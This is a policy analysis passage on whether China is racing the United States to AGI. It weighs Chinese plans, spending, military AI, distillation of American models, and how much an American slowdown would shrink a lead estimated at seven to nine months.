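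The plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in that direction. According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the Communist Party's recommendations for the plan listed six new drivers of growth. These include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI (AI that controls robots and other machines), but not AGI.

AGI does appear elsewhere in the government's plans. Business Standard's *Beyond AI* reports that Beijing intends to explore paths towards AGI, as well as expand AI Plus and encourage AI agents and embodied AI. Chan therefore went slightly too far when he told Congress that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, since it is one of their goals, though apparently a minor one. The language on semiconductors is much stronger. Chan notes that the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led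 export controls. He calls China's drive for a self-sufficient chip supply chain "Manhattan Project-like", the same phrase that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used in 2024 for the AGI program it wanted in America.

In January 2026, Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). In the same speech, he warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told officials to fit AI into existing industries.

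China has domestic reasons for this emphasis. According to Enikos, a Greek news site summarizing reporting by the *New York Times*, China's leaders want robots to replace workers as the population ages and shrinks, and digital versions of big-city doctors to treat patients in poor rural areas. China would have these problems whatever the United States did. This is the part of its AI program that depends least on American behavior and least resembles a race to superintelligence.

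Beijing also cares about control. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. That priority gives the ruling party a reason to be wary of a system nobody can steer, although it might also believe it could manage the risk better than anyone else.

### What the companies want

The companies talk about AGI far more than the planners do. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as two that say they are trying to achieve it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba, with Meta, among established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. But the Bloomberg report it cites for Alibaba is about AGI, which chief executive Eddie Wu had made the company's primary objective. Better evidence for the superintelligence claim came in September 2025, when Wu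 told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. NBC News reported the next month that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that leaders of Chinese laboratories were openly discussing recursive self-improvement by late 2026. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though he adds that opinion could shift quickly.

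The goal of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is harder to determine. Chan describes its technical work, including a way to process very long texts with much less memory and a model that stores its parameters in a compressed format. Such work would be equally useful for reaching AGI with few chips and for selling a cheap product.

Chinese founders have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, because the term attracts investors and ambitious engineers in Hangzhou and Beijing as it does in San Francisco. Even if a founder sincerely wants to build AGI, that doesn't mean the Chinese government has decided to pursue it. If the government ever did, though, it would not have to start from nothing, because companies under its jurisdiction already have the researchers and the intention.

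### Money

Beijing would probably pay for the largest training runs it could if it believed that whoever reached AGI first would rule the rest, but spending so far suggests that it isn't doing so. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, and as of April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year.

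State money makes up part of the difference. Economists cited by Enikos estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of under $8 billion a year. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. If all of that money arrives, it would be comparable to the $285 billion that private investors put into American AI that year. But the promises cover much more than frontier models. For example, embodied AI is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

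Low spending on frontier models could also reflect a shortage of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as concentrating on deployment "in recognition of its own constraints", and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. The spending totals don't show how much of it is choice.

The way China distributes its computing power is slightly better evidence of its aims. TechRadar reports that earlier provincial spending left data centers with so much idle capacity that the authorities began selling the surplus. Some of the chips in those data centers may be useless for training a frontier model, but a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have gathered its good chips in a few places.

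### The army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare. It covers the use of AI in command and control, finding and striking targets, logistics, and weapons, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's (2026) account of the Commission's latest annual report. The year before, the Commission described an AI-driven electronic warfare system that could detect and suppress American radar as far away as Guam and Alaska, according to Fox News' *China military reaches 'war footing' with new missile silos* (2025).

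In the 2026 report, the commissioners find that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's best chips for military AI because Huawei's and Cambricon's are not as good. They write that China is evading export controls to obtain "the most advanced semiconductors that underpin its intelligentization drive". Anthropic adds that the PLA already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

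In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in 2025, the technology analyst Paul Triolo wrote that all the companies developing China's most advanced models were civilian and had little or no connection to the military. That claim is now hard to maintain without exceptions. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions, and the House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex of its November 2026 report to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. DeepSeek is a less clear case because its models are open-weight, so an army could download them without having any ties to the company.

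China's military purchasing is strong evidence that it wants to use AI to win wars, but weak evidence that it wants AGI, since any modern army would like faster targeting and better drones. China's military use of AI may matter more to American defense planners than whether it wants AGI. It supports denying the PLA chips, but has much less bearing on whether OpenAI or Anthropic should train its next model sooner.

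General models do blur this distinction, because a state that wants only useful tools could acquire a dangerous general capability while building them. The House committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview five months earlier, and only to selected partners.

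### Free models and foreign dependence

The House committee claims that Beijing encourages companies to give open-weight models away so that foreigners come to depend on them. Its evidence includes an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, that the country's open-source AI should gain "international influence". The committee also cites state-academy researchers who see the strategy as a mix of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help the developers bear heavy losses.

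The committee thinks the next phase has begun. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Chan offers a less calculated explanation for part of this, presenting open release as a way for companies with less money and computing power than their American competitors to win users around the world. Both explanations can be true, since a government can back a practice that companies adopted for their own reasons. The cabinet instruction shows that Beijing wants the influence, even if companies thought of open release first.

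But seeking this kind of influence is different from seeking superintelligence. A government that expected AGI to give its owner dominance over everyone else would have little reason to let people everywhere download its best models. Free models fit better with the "alternative pathways to AI leadership" that researchers at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describe, which rely on factories and robots. If Beijing restricted foreign access to its best models, that would fit the House committee's theory about dependence, and would also be an early sign that the leadership had begun to see frontier AI as too valuable to share.

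### Two readings

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him and largely agrees. It points out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and that China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. It also notes that American technology companies do much of the lobbying about the Chinese threat. In earlier cases, groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

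A secret program might not show up in this kind of evidence. But it would be hard to hide completely, because frontier training needs enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and Chinese laboratories constantly complain that they lack the chips.

Garrison Lovely objects that the Commission's 2024 report called for a race to AGI without citing evidence of Chinese intent. If he is right, the commissioners' call lacked support when they made it, though evidence may have existed elsewhere or emerged since. The Commission's 2026 findings on military chips do not resolve his objection, because they concern weapons and targeting.

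Anthropic makes the better case for alarm, because its argument does not depend on Beijing wanting superintelligence today. It argues that the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to reach the frontier, and that the Party has authority over those laboratories. The Party can therefore use whatever they build. If a Chinese laboratory had produced something like Mythos Preview first, the Party would have been first to get a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself.

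Chinese officials give this reading some support. In September 2026 one called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), and Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, discussed an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, jacquesthibs notes, and may not have reflected a change of policy. A leader who takes an intelligence explosion seriously might conclude that everyone should avoid one, or that China must get there first.

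Rendall and colleagues make the stronger case about China's present aims. The plans, the scattered funding and the free models all look like an effort to spread AI through the economy and the army, with AGI as one research goal among many. Anthropic is right, however, that this is only somewhat reassuring. China already has laboratories whose founders want AGI, and its leaders can change their minds faster than anyone can build a data center. The premise that China "is running for the same prize, or soon will be" is probably false about the present and uncertain about the future.

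Triolo describes how China's approach might change. The country's main planning agency, which approves AI data centers, could decide that the contest had come down to one or two companies and direct China's best computing power to them. American intelligence agencies could watch for such a decision.

### What American policy has changed

China's aims may depend partly on what the United States does. Chip controls are the best test of this so far, because they began early enough for their effects to show.

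Chan believes two sets of American measures sent China's chip effort "into high gear". First, the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Then came the export controls of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent.

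Chinese companies also bought many foreign chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML sold 70 percent of its advanced immersion lithography systems to China in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025).

Anthropic doubts that the export controls made much difference to Chinese policy. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years before them, and Chinese chipmakers still struggle. Chan's own history, which traces the industry's ambitions back decades and mentions a 2014 plan to lead the world in every major segment by 2030, partly supports this. The sales figures are also ambiguous. Nvidia lost market share partly because Washington barred it from selling its best products, and Chinese firms may have bought lithography machines early because they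 expected the rules to tighten.

The export controls probably made China's existing wish for self-sufficiency more urgent and gave private companies a reason to share it. Before the controls, a Chinese AI laboratory had little reason to struggle with Huawei chips when it could buy Nvidia's. Now Chinese laboratories work with domestic chipmakers to fit software and hardware together.

American pressure has changed how China gets chips, but this does not show that it made Beijing want AGI, and it may have reduced Beijing's interest. Chan and Rhodium both think that a shortage of computing power is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency and practical uses. If so, some of China's apparent lack of interest in a race to AGI results from the export controls, and it might fade if Washington lifted them. This complicates the argument of critics such as Triolo, who cite China's modest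 aims as a reason to relax the controls. The critics can reply that the effect is temporary, because the controls are also pushing China to build an industry that Washington cannot cut off.

American progress may influence China more directly than American rules do. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared his country's position to sharpening swords while the other side set up a Gatling gun. Triolo, like Rendall and colleagues, worries that China could start racing because it believes America already is. In 2025 Triolo thought officials in Beijing knew the American theory that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. They have heard more about that theory since then. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that in September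 2026 China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence".

The quarrel that month over Amodei's call to slow down shows how hard it would be to send Beijing a different message. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, gathered Chinese experts who saw no real difference between American officials who refused any moratorium and executives who asked for a slower pace. They thought both groups wanted to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, dismissed the executives' proposal: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

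A scholar at Fudan University made a more careful version of the argument in the Global Times. He wrote that speeding up AI development to overwhelm a rival adds to the pressure to deploy first, that a slowdown meant to preserve a lead cannot win lasting trust, and that both make each side more afraid of the other. He wanted the two countries to exchange safety assessments and information about major risks.

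Articles like these show the message Beijing wants to send, which may not match what its leaders say in private. But the suspicion has a basis, because Amodei asked for a slower pace, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that he wanted to slow both countries while keeping America in front.

People in the Chinese AI industry don't feel much urgency about slowing down. Some engineers at leading laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because they were still months or more behind the Americans. China's internet regulator has warned that AI might one day compete with humans for control, and Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but Beijing has still defended the pace of its AI development.

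So advocates of racing are right about one part of their second premise. A unilateral American slowdown, especially one combined with tighter chip controls, would probably not persuade China to slow down too. But developing AI to catch up is less dangerous than sprinting for superintelligence, and the available evidence does not show that China would sprint regardless of what America did. American racing could still make such a sprint more likely.

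### Two races against misjudged rivals

The United States has misjudged a rival's weapons program before, with different results.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and the German army soon began a uranium program. In 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists directing the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

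The German program soon fell far behind. That year the army gave up control of it, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg left Albert Speer, the armaments minister, with the impression that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists continued working on a small scale but never produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

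In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made toward an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project once he learned that Germany was not building one. The others carried on, and the United States used the weapon against Japan the next August. The original reason for the race had disappeared, but by then the project had other purposes and strong momentum.

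The missile gap began with a real success in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have about 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that they would have 1,000 in 1961 and the United States would have 70. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

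In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the number at four, fewer than the United States had.

Analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and many people in Washington took this as a forecast of how many the Soviets would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Observers could make the same mistake with China by treating a company's ability to train a frontier model, or a founder's speech about superintelligence, as a national decision.

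Even after learning the truth, the Kennedy administration went ahead with building a large force that eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his weakness. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had built the large arsenal that Americans had wrongly feared in 1958.

Neither case fits China closely. Germany never came near a bomb, and the Soviet missile force of 1961 was tiny, whereas Chinese laboratories publish capable AI models that anyone can test. China's capability is real, but how Beijing wants to use it is uncertain. Satellite photographs can't settle that question, because a data center training a frontier model may look much like one running software for hospitals.

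The consequences of a mistake also differ. Given what scientists knew in 1941, racing Hitler to the bomb was a sensible precaution, because a German monopoly would have been catastrophic and building the bomb first did not make that monopoly more likely. With AI, the race itself may cause a disaster, either by provoking China or by producing systems that no one controls.

Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for them to have one.

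## How large the American lead is and what slowing down would do to it

Dario Amodei accepts that pacing has a limit. He writes in his September essay that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, a passage Qian discusses in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, was blunter about the same worry. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

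Chinese laboratories advance partly by following American ones, so an American slowdown may also slow them. Both men instead assume that a month of delay shortens the lead by a month, which would be right if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long ago an American model first beat its score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to a peak of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

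Part of that range comes from the timing of releases. The measured gap grows by a day every day between Chinese releases, then shrinks suddenly when a new model comes out. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap by this method was more than eight months.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch puts DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the strongest Chinese models that December, between about 141 and 147 points. The American frontier had gained roughly 0.8 points a month since GPT-4, so that range covers almost eight months of progress. The three-year average is much more reliable than any single comparison.

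Some well-known figures for the American lead measure test scores instead of time. According to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, the American advantage on MMLU, a test of language understanding, shrank from 17.5 percent at the end of 2023 to 0.3 percent in 2024. Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent also measures a difference in scores. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. Once most good models are near the top of a test, a follower can close the gap in points and still be as many months behind as before.

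Newer and harder tests tend to show a wider gap between American and Chinese models. In November 2026 the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one scored 47 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

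The gap also varies by skill. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the excitement in June over GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work (long tasks done with software tools). In cybersecurity, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in August that Chinese organizations would have a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic announced it. If the comparison that the House Homeland Security Committee reported is right, Zhipu's model reached Mythos Preview's level at building cyberattacks in September, only five months after the announcement.

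Estimates of the lag for open-weight models are often shorter. Mozilla put them three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. For years, comparing open models with the frontier was nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because almost all the leading Chinese models were open. The comparison is becoming a less useful guide to China, since Alibaba and others now keep some of their best models closed.

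All these methods date a model from its public release, so they miss models that laboratories are still keeping in-house. An essay in ChinaTalk on what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, for a total of about nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but the lead is surely longer than release dates suggest. A laboratory can use an unreleased model for its own research, while competitors cannot test or copy it.

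Seven to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead in late 2026, though the lead is smaller in coding and cyber. Chinese developers don't dispute that they are behind. At a conference in Beijing in January, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models said a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

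### Where the lead comes from

Most of the lead comes from compute. ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimates the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead.

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so the lead grows by about the same amount each time the ratio of one side's compute to the other's doubles. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, and each adds about three and a quarter months to the lead.

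Other estimates of the ratio differ. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of total capacity and China 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six. IFP's August 2026 report put it at about ten. The estimates have different dates, and national totals include computers that no frontier laboratory uses.

The length of the lead in months is no more certain. In August IFP wrote that a tenfold advantage gave the United States a lead of about eight months, and that stopping distillation might add seven more, for a total of 15. But if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, a tenfold one should be worth less than 11. The extra seven months came from an estimate by the American industry, which wants the government to act against distillation, so the lower total may be safer.

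Much of the American compute advantage comes from export controls, and it would be larger if the controls didn't leak. IFP calculates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage in producing AI computing power but only a tenfold advantage in access to it. Washington has approved the sale of some powerful chips to China, smugglers bring in others, and foundries such as TSMC may be making chips for Chinese companies that order through fronts in other countries. Chinese developers also rent computing power, and the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on top Nvidia chips in Thailand.

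In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They went to use about 300 rented servers full of Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours, which reports the trip, expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Restrictions on China's access to AI chips seem to work where governments enforce them. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases since Washington tightened its rules on rented compute in November 2026, and data centers in the region have spare capacity. The postponed releases are weak evidence, since laboratories miss dates for many reasons,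 but idle chips in Malaysia are hard to explain if Chinese customers could still get them.

IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the American access advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* predicts a lead of years if Washington cut China off completely from chips, models and chipmaking tools.

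China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which the total computing power of Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's technology is improving faster than the quantity it produces. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's links between chips were more than ten times as fast as the standard connection on one of Huawei's chips, but Huawei then built a system with links a little less than half as fast as Nvidia's.

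Qian doubts that China's engineers, electricity or data would matter much during a slowdown, although people who expect China to catch up anyway usually point to them. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips but can't replace the chips it lacks, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web.

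Chinese laboratories might also make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, as DeepSeek did for a time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to close a tenfold gap. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, so the company with more chips can test more ideas. American laboratories can also read what Chinese ones publish, so a good Chinese idea soon helps both sides.

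### How China makes up the difference

If compute alone should put China 13 months behind and the measured gap is about half that, something else is helping China keep up. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another.

Distillation is the best-known kind of drafting, and it has become more valuable as the leaders' methods have become more expensive. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving a score, up from about a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the finished model's outputs can skip most of those attempts. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China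 increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

A follower saves money in other ways too. It can wait to buy the same kinds of data and practice problems as the leader for much less, and it can skip research directions that the leader has shown to be dead ends. It can also learn the leader's secrets from researchers who change jobs or talk at parties, and from spies.

Disclosures in 2026 showed how widespread distillation had become. According to Senate testimony by Toner (2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on agentic coding. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and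 had hidden their access behind third-party services. In September, Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

These counts come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders can't easily check which exchanges were for training. Toner describes the offense as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a technique the industry widely accepts. American developers use it too. Thinking Machines, for example, reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*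 (2026).

Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese companies are similar. IFP thinks it recovers about six and a half of the 13 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving those companies four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI weakly favors the view that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

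The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because they rely on some of the same evidence. IFP calibrated its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, which are also the first evidence Epoch considers. The results were very uneven. A 7-billion-parameter student model came within five points of R1 on a mathematics test but fell 22 points short on difficult science questions.

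Some specialists think distillation matters less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, says it gives a useful head start in teaching a model to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and doubts that losing it would greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. He adds that Western laboratories do something similar when they pay human experts to write out solutions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefit as "very jagged", meaning that it is large for skills the lagging laboratory has not yet learned to train and modest for others. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything.

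Six and a half months is therefore probably too precise, but a large effect is likely. Chinese companies went to great lengths to collect those messages, and they are closest to the frontier in agentic coding, where they seem to have copied most. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the benefit also spreads, because once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can freely distill from the Chinese model.

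New defenses will test these estimates. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and it expects to lose perhaps 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in less than 1 percent.

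Cutting the data Chinese labs get from American models by 90 percent may reduce the benefit by less than that. Epoch estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A 90 percent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still more than enough for a model like R1, while a 99 percent cut would have left it with 1 billion, which is too few.

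Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defenses. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding Claude's reasoning does little to protect its coding skills, because users can still see each file it edits and each test it runs. A Chinese laboratory can copy those steps and check whether the code works.

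### Whether a faster leader pulls the follower along

Some experts compare China's laboratories to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it, and who speeds up when the boat does. On this view, American racing makes China reach each new level of capability sooner.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to share part of this view. He barred the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. The Information, an American publication, reported instead that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

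Against this stands Anthropic's argument that an advantage in compute compounds, which could put the United States 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's figure assumes tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In its pessimistic scenario, which has neither, American laboratories keep advancing and Chinese ones stay a few months behind. So even Anthropic does not expect speed alone to lengthen the lead while China can still use American chips and models to keep up.

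Speed does widen the gap in capability at any given moment. Chinese equivalents of new American models usually arrive four to six months later. If American progress doubled in speed and copying still took that long, the lead would still be four to six months, but each month would contain twice as much progress. An advocate of racing can reasonably value that. But China would also reach every dangerous capability sooner, which would leave less time to prepare for, say, a cheap Chinese model that can break into hospital networks.

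The evidence so far fits either account. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. In August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration at the frontier, according to IFP, but Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend.

The best argument for speed is that a company could use its private models to build better private models. Chinese laboratories couldn't distill models they had no access to, so the American lead could grow without appearing in any public test. To keep benefiting from American work, they would have to rely mostly on theft. IFP warns that AI companies can't currently stop a capable state from stealing a model's parameters, and that a model able to automate AI research would be an obvious target. If a company raced to build such a model before it could protect it, a single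 theft might erase the whole lead.

### What a month of restraint costs

The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast by IFP or anyone else. It takes the estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and assumes that the lead before drafting is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio. A ratio of *r* then gives a lead of 13 × ln(*r*)/ln(16) months.

The table shows how many months the American lead would be if American laboratories cut the compute they use for frontier development to a half or a quarter, while Chinese laboratories kept all of theirs. It covers two assumptions about distillation, one in which distillation always recovers 6.5 months and one in which it always recovers half the lead.

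| Compute ratio | Lead before drafting | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

Giving up half the compute would shorten the American lead by between about a month and a half and a little over three months. Giving up three-quarters would either halve the lead or erase it.

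Both assumptions are plausible. If distillation works like having four times as many chips, it should be worth the same number of months whatever the ratio. But a student model learns less from a teacher model that is barely ahead of it, and nothing from one at the same level, so the benefit has to shrink as the gap closes. The actual benefit is probably between what the two assumptions imply, and closer to the second when the lead is small.

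If export controls also halved China's compute, the ratio would return to 16 and the lead to six and a half months under either assumption. And if the new defenses cut the time recovered through distillation to two months, American laboratories could give up half their compute and still lead by 7.75 months, more than the original six and a half.

Small safety measures would barely shorten the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of the specific rules safety advocates propose at perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that means 2 percent less compute, the lead would shrink by about three days.

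If American laboratories instead stopped developing models completely but kept selling existing ones, Chinese laboratories would probably catch up in about seven months, since they could go on copying those models. To go further, they would have to do their own research. On compute alone, they would need about 13 months to reach the level where the Americans had stopped. A halt of a year or more that China did not join would therefore put the American lead in real danger.

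A serious weakness of the formula is that it assumes compute will keep turning into capability as it has in the past. If AI comes to do most AI research, a modest difference in compute could matter far more than it does now.

### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two policies that it thinks Congress might accept and that might do some good. One would limit what laboratories can use, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. The other would let them keep building but make them hold new models back longer for safety tests.

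ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to erase much of the American lead, but not all of it. Its reasons are those in the table and China's shortage of chips.

The main objection to a rule against automating AI research is Anthropic's argument about compounding. Such a rule would give up the process that might make the American lead grow, and China might not follow the rule. China could run far fewer automated researchers than American companies could, but that might still be better than running none. The objection is stronger against a strict ban than against a cap that leaves American companies with several times China's compute.

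When laboratories slow the riskiest research, IFP would like them to put the spare chips into safety work and serving customers. Serving more customers would give Chinese companies more outputs to buy and copy, so such a policy would need strong defenses against distillation.

Limits also become riskier the longer they last. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over two or three years but is much less sure about what happens after that, when Chinese factories may be making better chips, so a cap that expired after a year or two would be much safer than a permanent one.

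Delaying releases seems likely to reduce the American lead less than slowing development would. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap, counting unreleased models, would probably hold and might widen.

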